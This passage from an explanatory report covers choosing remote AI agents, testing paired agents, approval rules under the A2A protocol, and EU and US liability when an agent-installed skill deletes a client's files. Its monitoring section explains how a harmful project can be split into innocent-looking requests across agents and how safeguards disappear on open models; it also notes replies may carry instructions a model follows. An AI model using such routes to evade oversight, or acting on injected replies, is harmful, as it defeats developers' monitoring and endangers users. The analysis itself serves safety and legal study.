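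Descriptions were a weak guide to performance even among good candidates. When search methods ranked 20 of the best agents for each specific request, the top choice scored at most 67 out of 100, compared with 51 for a random order. Wu and colleagues also gave agents small trial tasks before ranking them. Three of the four ranking methods improved by less than one point and the fourth got worse by 1.7, although the researchers call the benefit substantial.

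Sales language may make descriptions even less useful. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested five models on tool listings, which contain the same kind of free text as agent cards. All five favoured sales copy over neutral descriptions and gave checkable claims no more weight than plain praise. Warning the models about this helped only one. The paper recommends that registries show abilities and limits in fixed fields, keep sales text away from the agent making the choice, and randomise the order of listings.

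### Assessing two agents together

A developer can test its model thoroughly and still not know what the model can do with a capable partner. Suppose that, on some group of dangerous tasks, agent A succeeds 20% of the time alone, agent B succeeds 30% of the time, and together they succeed 45% of the time. Neither developer's test would have found the 45%. The pairing itself adds

45% − max(20%, 30%) = 15 percentage points,

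because someone who wanted the ability could already have gone straight to B. If B could do everything alone, the pairing would add only convenience. None of the experiments above measures this difference for dangerous tasks.

Remote agents are harder to include in a test than skills. Testers can download a skill registry and read every file, but a remote agent stays on its operator's servers. The operator can replace the agent's model without changing its card, so a test result may be out of date the next day. Testers could pair the model being tested with a strong agent of their own as a stand-in, but they would have to guess which abilities real remote agents have.

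Monitoring is also harder. If A's developer hosts the model, the developer can see the message A sends and the result that comes back, but not how B produced that result. B's developer sees one piece of the job and may not know its purpose, so someone could divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent.

Delegation has one safety advantage over installation because B can refuse. Its developer may have tested the model, added safeguards and set up its own monitoring, whereas a skill is just text and code. This advantage disappears if B's operator runs an open model with the safeguards removed.

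### What a person should approve

If the bookkeeper's harness requires approval only when the agent installs something, the agent can send the task to the accounting firm without approval. The bookkeeper has three other decisions to make.

| Decision | In the bookkeeper's case | What A2A provides |
|---|---|---|
| Which data may leave | Whether the firm may see clients' names and bank details | No limit on what a message contains |
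| What the agent may spend | The firm's fee, and a cap on extras | Nothing; a separate protocol handles authorisation of payments |
| What authority goes with the task | Whether the firm's agent may only read the accounts or also change them | A way to pause and ask, but no rules for what an approval covers |

AGNTCY illustrates the pause with the example of an engineer who asks an agent to find out why an online checkout is slow, and to fix it if that is safe. The agent passes the problem to a specialist agent, which finds that restarting the payment service would help. A restart needs approval, so the specialist pauses its task, the first agent pauses its own, and the request goes to the engineer. The engineer sees one specific action alongside the original goal, which is much easier to judge than the command alone.

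This is partly a proposal. The pause is in A2A 1.0, but the protocol doesn't define how much the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. AGNTCY is still designing a permission that applies to one task and expires with it. Companies also have no standard way yet to link their own approval rules to the pause. A message doesn't name the skill it requests, so the receiving agent has no fixed label to check against a rule when the work arrives.

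The pause also comes too late to protect the data, because the firm's agent already has the invoices when it stops to ask for authority. A careless or dishonest agent might never ask. The client's harness should request approval before the first message to a new agent, showing what it will send, to whom and at what cost. The rule about new destinations in the previous section would cover this. Passwords need extra care, because every agent in a chain can read a password included in the messages. Ghumare recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, through a separate channel.

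### Whether this is just buying an online service

One could argue that remote agents need no special treatment. People already send their accounts to online services whose software they can't inspect, relying on contracts and reputation. A remote agent runs no code on the customer's computer and leaves no instructions behind for later sessions, so it may well be safer than a stranger's skill.

The reply works well when a person or company has chosen the supplier. If the bookkeeper already uses the accounting firm, letting an agent deliver the invoices changes little, and asking the bookkeeper about every delivery would be a nuisance. A company could likewise approve a list of remote agents, with a spending limit and a rule about which data each may receive.

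The comparison is weaker when the agent picks an unfamiliar remote agent mid-task. A person buying a service usually has time to compare suppliers and read the terms, while the agents in Microsoft's market often took the first offer. An ordinary online service also usually requires specific details, such as the destination and dates for Kayak's plugin. An A2A message is free text with attachments, so the agent decides how much to reveal. The reply is also free text, and the client's model may follow instructions in it. For payments and other high-stakes transactions, Bansal and colleagues favour agents that help a person decide over agents that decide alone.

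## Who is legally responsible for what a skill adds

A self-employed gardener shares an online folder with a bookkeeper, who tells an agent to sort the receipts in it. The agent finds a free skill for removing duplicate files on a public registry and installs it under a general permission the bookkeeper gave months earlier. The skill lets the agent compare and delete files across a whole online drive, an ability the model's developer never tested. The skill's script wrongly treats any two files with the same name as copies, so it deletes many of the receipts, along with family photos in the same folder. Recovering the photos costs the gardener €900. The receipts can't be recovered, so the gardener files a tax return late and pays a €2,000 penalty.

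The gardener might blame the model's developer, the maker of the harness, the skill's author, the registry or the bookkeeper. Public authorities enforce safety regulation such as the EU's AI Act, and a company that breaks it may pay a fine without the gardener receiving anything. Compensation comes from liability law. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in October 2025 because Parliament and the member states' governments could not agree. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this leaves mainly product liability and national law.

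### The model developer and the one-third rule

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model or system and brings it to the EU market under their own name. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which is presumed if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

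According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties began on 2 August 2025, and from 2 August 2026 the Commission can impose fines for breaches. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's rules for models and systems cover them, and that a model's use of tools can count towards classifying it as a systemic risk. It calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary". The model developer's duties continue after release, and under the code of practice, access to new tools can be a reason to update a model's safety report. Uuk (2026) reported in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But these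 duties concern much larger risks than a bug in a third-party file-sorting script.

Someone who changes a model can become a provider too. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, this happens when

compute used for the change > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a change would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to pass the threshold. If a person can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other, as the law firm Freshfields explains. A skill involves no training, so it adds nothing toward the threshold, however many skills an agent installs.

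The one-third figure is only an indicator, though. According to another law firm, Slaughter and May, the underlying test is whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A skill can make a large difference to what an agent does, as the flood-risk skill in SkillsBench did, which raises the question of whether the author of such a skill could be a provider.

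Adding a skill probably doesn't make someone the provider of a model under the EU's AI Act, because a skill changes only the system around the model, not its weights. But *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Act's definitions leave it uncertain what belongs to the model, and so who becomes a provider after a change. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. The high threshold for becoming a provider makes practical sense, because without it a hobbyist who publishes a page of instructions could take on duties that lawmakers wrote for AI companies.

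### Skills that change a high-risk system

The AI Act has another rule about changes, which doesn't depend on compute and applies to high-risk systems, including those for hiring, education, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. Sorting receipts isn't a high-risk use, so the rule would not help the gardener. It could apply if the bookkeeper's agent ranked job applicants and installed a skill for scoring video interviews.

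Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the original safety assessment did not foresee or plan for it, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change becomes the system's provider, and the system needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a retailer that adds video analysis to its hiring system and starts using the system for internal promotions. These changes would probably be substantial modifications if nobody had assessed them in advance. The paper also lists new external tools and agent scaffolding among the changes that can alter a system's risks.

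A harness maker might reply that it foresaw the change, since it designed the agent to install skills. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) accepts this only in part. An agent that picks a tool from a documented catalogue is behaving as planned, if the provider tested and assessed that behaviour. An agent that finds new uses for tools, or combines them to go beyond its documented purpose, is a much harder case. A registry with over a million listings is hardly a documented catalogue, so a general statement that "the agent may install skills" should not be enough to show that the maker foresaw the change.

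Nannini and colleagues think the law fits agents badly because it is designed for separate, datable changes, whereas an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory grows. They recommend keeping dated snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules. A new skill is easier to date than a gradual change in memory, because its installation is a single event that a harness can log.

It is also unclear who made the change, because the bookkeeper never chose the video skill and the skill's author never touched the bookkeeper's system. Under a related rule, a person who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. Schnurr considers this rule "not well-suited" to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

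The Commission may avoid part of this problem by treating the harness maker as the provider of a high-risk system from the start. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its maker presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines also cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A company that advertised an agent able to learn any job from a registry would struggle to show that it had excluded high-risk uses such as hiring.

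The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Other EU laws probably don't close the gap for the gardener. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the general product safety rules probably don't apply to software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to much of this software, but only covers security against attack. So probably no EU law requires in advance that an ordinary agent avoid harming people through its normal operation.

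### The harness maker and the new product liability rules

Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took care. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it online. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products. But if a later update substantially modifies an older harness, the directive treats the result as a new product, so the new rules could apply.

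Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. The gardener could claim the €900 for the photos but not the €2,000 penalty, because the penalty is a purely financial loss that follows from the loss of business records.

One of the gardener's two arguments against the harness maker is that the skill became a component of the harness. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it added the component itself, or authorised or consented to someone else adding it. A manufacturer does not consent merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid an addition.

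In an example from the European Parliament and Council, a television's maker is liable for defects in a video app that it presents as included, even though the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. If a harness can simply read any SKILL.md file, its maker has probably not consented to the skills a user adds. A harness is closer to the television example if it comes with a search skill and its maker promises that the agent will find whatever it needs. No court has been able to rule on this distinction, because the rules do not apply yet.

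The other argument is that the harness is defective because it lets an agent run third-party code on a user's files without adequate checks. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to acquire new features after sale and the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with it. A manufacturer that designs a product to be capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and warnings alone can't make an unsafe product safe.

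This is probably the gardener's better argument, because it doesn't depend on the harness maker's consent to the particular skill. It would also work against a maker whose agent installed a malicious skill, because another person's wrongdoing doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for its own defect. The harness maker could answer that people can't reasonably expect it to check a million skills. The gardener might reply that the maker could at least have prevented the script from deleting files without permission.

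The model's developer could face a similar claim, since a model is software and can be a component of the harness. The gardener would have to show that the model was defective, for example because it ran deletion commands without checking what they would remove. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the harness maker's design or instructions caused the defect.

Normally the gardener must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the evidence makes the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the case is still too technical to prove fully, the gardener only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, although the company can rebut this.

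Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. They can't make its protection stronger or weaker overall, but they have some choices. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a state may remove that defence for particular kinds of product. National law also determines how much compensation is due and whether it covers distress over the photos. If a state misses the deadline, the gardener generally can't use the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

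### The skill's author

The skill's author made the mistake but may be the hardest party to hold liable under the directive, which excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist wrote the skill and put it in a public repository, the gardener has no product liability claim against the hobbyist. A company that builds the skill into its own product takes on the liability instead.

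However, the directive covers products that businesses supply without charge in the course of trade, so a court could well treat the free skills that Cloudflare and Stripe publish for their own services as commercial. The exclusion also doesn't apply if the supplier takes personal data in exchange for the software and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

The directive may not cover a skill that contains only text, because it doesn't count information, such as e-books or the mere source code of software, as a product. The duplicate-file skill has a script that runs, so it is probably software. If it had contained only the sentence "delete files with the same name", its author could argue that it was information, like a bad paragraph in a manual.

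The gardener could respond that a manual doesn't operate a computer, while an agent follows a skill's text much as a processor follows a program. The directive treats digital files that control machine tools and 3D printers as products for a similar reason. But that rule covers only files for making physical objects, not instructions for agents.

### The registry

An online platform that acts as a manufacturer, importer or distributor has the same liability as any other company in that role. A platform that only brings buyers and sellers together can be liable only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied it. Even then, it is liable only if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

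A public skills registry will usually avoid this rule. In the example, the hobbyist isn't a trader and the gardener never visited the site. A registry that put its own name on a skill would be more likely to be liable, because a person who puts their brand on a product counts as its manufacturer. Vercel therefore faces more risk from its own skills on skills.sh than from the strangers' skills it lists there.

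### The bookkeeper

The gardener's most obvious claim is against the bookkeeper, the only party who might have to pay for the tax penalty. The gardener hired the bookkeeper to look after financial records, so ordinary contract and negligence law applies. They would dispute whether a careful bookkeeper would have let an agent install software and delete a client's files unsupervised. A record that someone reviewed the skill would help the bookkeeper's defence, but a general permission given months earlier probably would not.

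Data protection law gives the gardener another possible claim, since the folder contained personal data. Nannini and colleagues describe guidance that the Spanish data protection authority published in February 2026. Under that guidance, the organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purposes remains responsible for what the agent does with the data. The Dutch authority took a similar position that month.

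The bookkeeper might even count as a manufacturer under the new directive. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the maker's liability. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and
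- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk.

A skill that lets an agent delete a whole drive could meet both conditions. "Putting into service" includes a first use in the course of business, so a court could apply the rule to the bookkeeper but not to someone who used the agent for a hobby. However, the harness maker designed the agent to acquire skills and should have foreseen that some would be dangerous. A better risk assessment would weaken the maker's case for passing liability to the bookkeeper.

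### The same case in the United States

In the United States, the gardener would rely mainly on state law. California generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to a California Senate analysis of a recent bill. That bill became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

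The section doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the loss or couldn't have foreseen it. The harness maker can't defend itself by saying that the agent chose the skill on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the skill's particular fault. That argument has weakened as evidence about bad skills has accumulated.

Product liability is less certain in the United States than in the EU because American courts have not agreed on when software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims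 against a chatbot company go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, a skill's script or the harness's installation system looks more like a product than a skill's advice does, though neither case involved an agent that installed anything.

| Party | The gardener's likely claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It trained a model that deletes files too readily | The immediate fault was in someone else's script |
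| Harness maker | Its design lets unreviewed code delete files | Whether the design is a product, and what precautions were reasonable |
| Skill's author | The script was careless | Whether the author owed a duty to a stranger, and whether the author has any money |
| Registry | It recommended a faulty skill | Federal protection for online services |
| Bookkeeper | Careless handling of a client's files | Fewest obstacles, because the two have a contract |

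Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract with each other, so the tax penalty would be hard to recover from anyone but the bookkeeper, as in the EU.

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied, so it would probably protect a registry that only lists skills. It is less clear whether it would protect a leaderboard or a "verified" badge, because appeals courts have disagreed about recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), one court held that Section 230 covered Facebook's automated suggestions. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another held that it did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression.

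A registry that sells skills would face more risk of liability than a free one. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery from an outside seller because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the order, which is much more than a free registry does.

California and New York also regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to follow a published safety framework and review it every year. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also publish a new report when they release a substantially modified model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was due to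 take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

These laws are about disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Adding a stranger's skill doesn't trigger a new report by itself, because the skill isn't a new version of the model. Neither law gives someone like the gardener a right to sue for compensation.

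### Proposals for dividing responsibility

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg want oversight to move towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates what agents do. For a single agent, that is largely the harness. If liability moved with oversight, the harness maker would pay for harm a skill causes. The maker is well placed to prevent that harm because it can check a skill before the agent runs it. However, users can alter a harness or choose a free one with no company behind it, so a strict rule might push people towards harnesses whose makers can't pay.

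Holding the person or company that runs the agent responsible is a simple rule. They choose the task, benefit from it and decide which files the agent can reach, and a victim can usually identify them. But a user such as a bookkeeper can't realistically inspect every script. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that human overseers can become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not have prevented. This objection is stronger when a product installs skills by default than when a user has turned off its warnings.

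A third proposal is strict liability for the developers of the most capable models. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued for a version of this in 2024 to make developers take account of catastrophic risks that ordinary negligence law may not deter. Strict liability is reasonable when a skill unlocks a dangerous ability already latent in the model, but it makes much less sense for the gardener, whose photos would have disappeared whichever model had run the script. Insurance could spread the cost, but Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers are using broad exclusions to reduce their coverage of AI.

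Lawmakers could instead make it easier to prove fault. The withdrawn AI liability directive would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Victims rarely have the logs that would show this, so there is a strong case for helping them. The new product liability rules already ease the burden of proof, but they don't cover purely financial losses like the tax penalty. The withdrawn directive might have helped the gardener recover that loss where national law allowed it.

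Schnurr's more modest proposal is for regulators to publish criteria and worked examples of what does and doesn't count as a substantial modification, as they already do for medical software. Companies could then tell in advance whether adding a skill would make them a provider. Skills change faster than official lists do, so the examples would have to describe what a skill lets an agent do, such as delete files or score job applicants, instead of naming particular skills.
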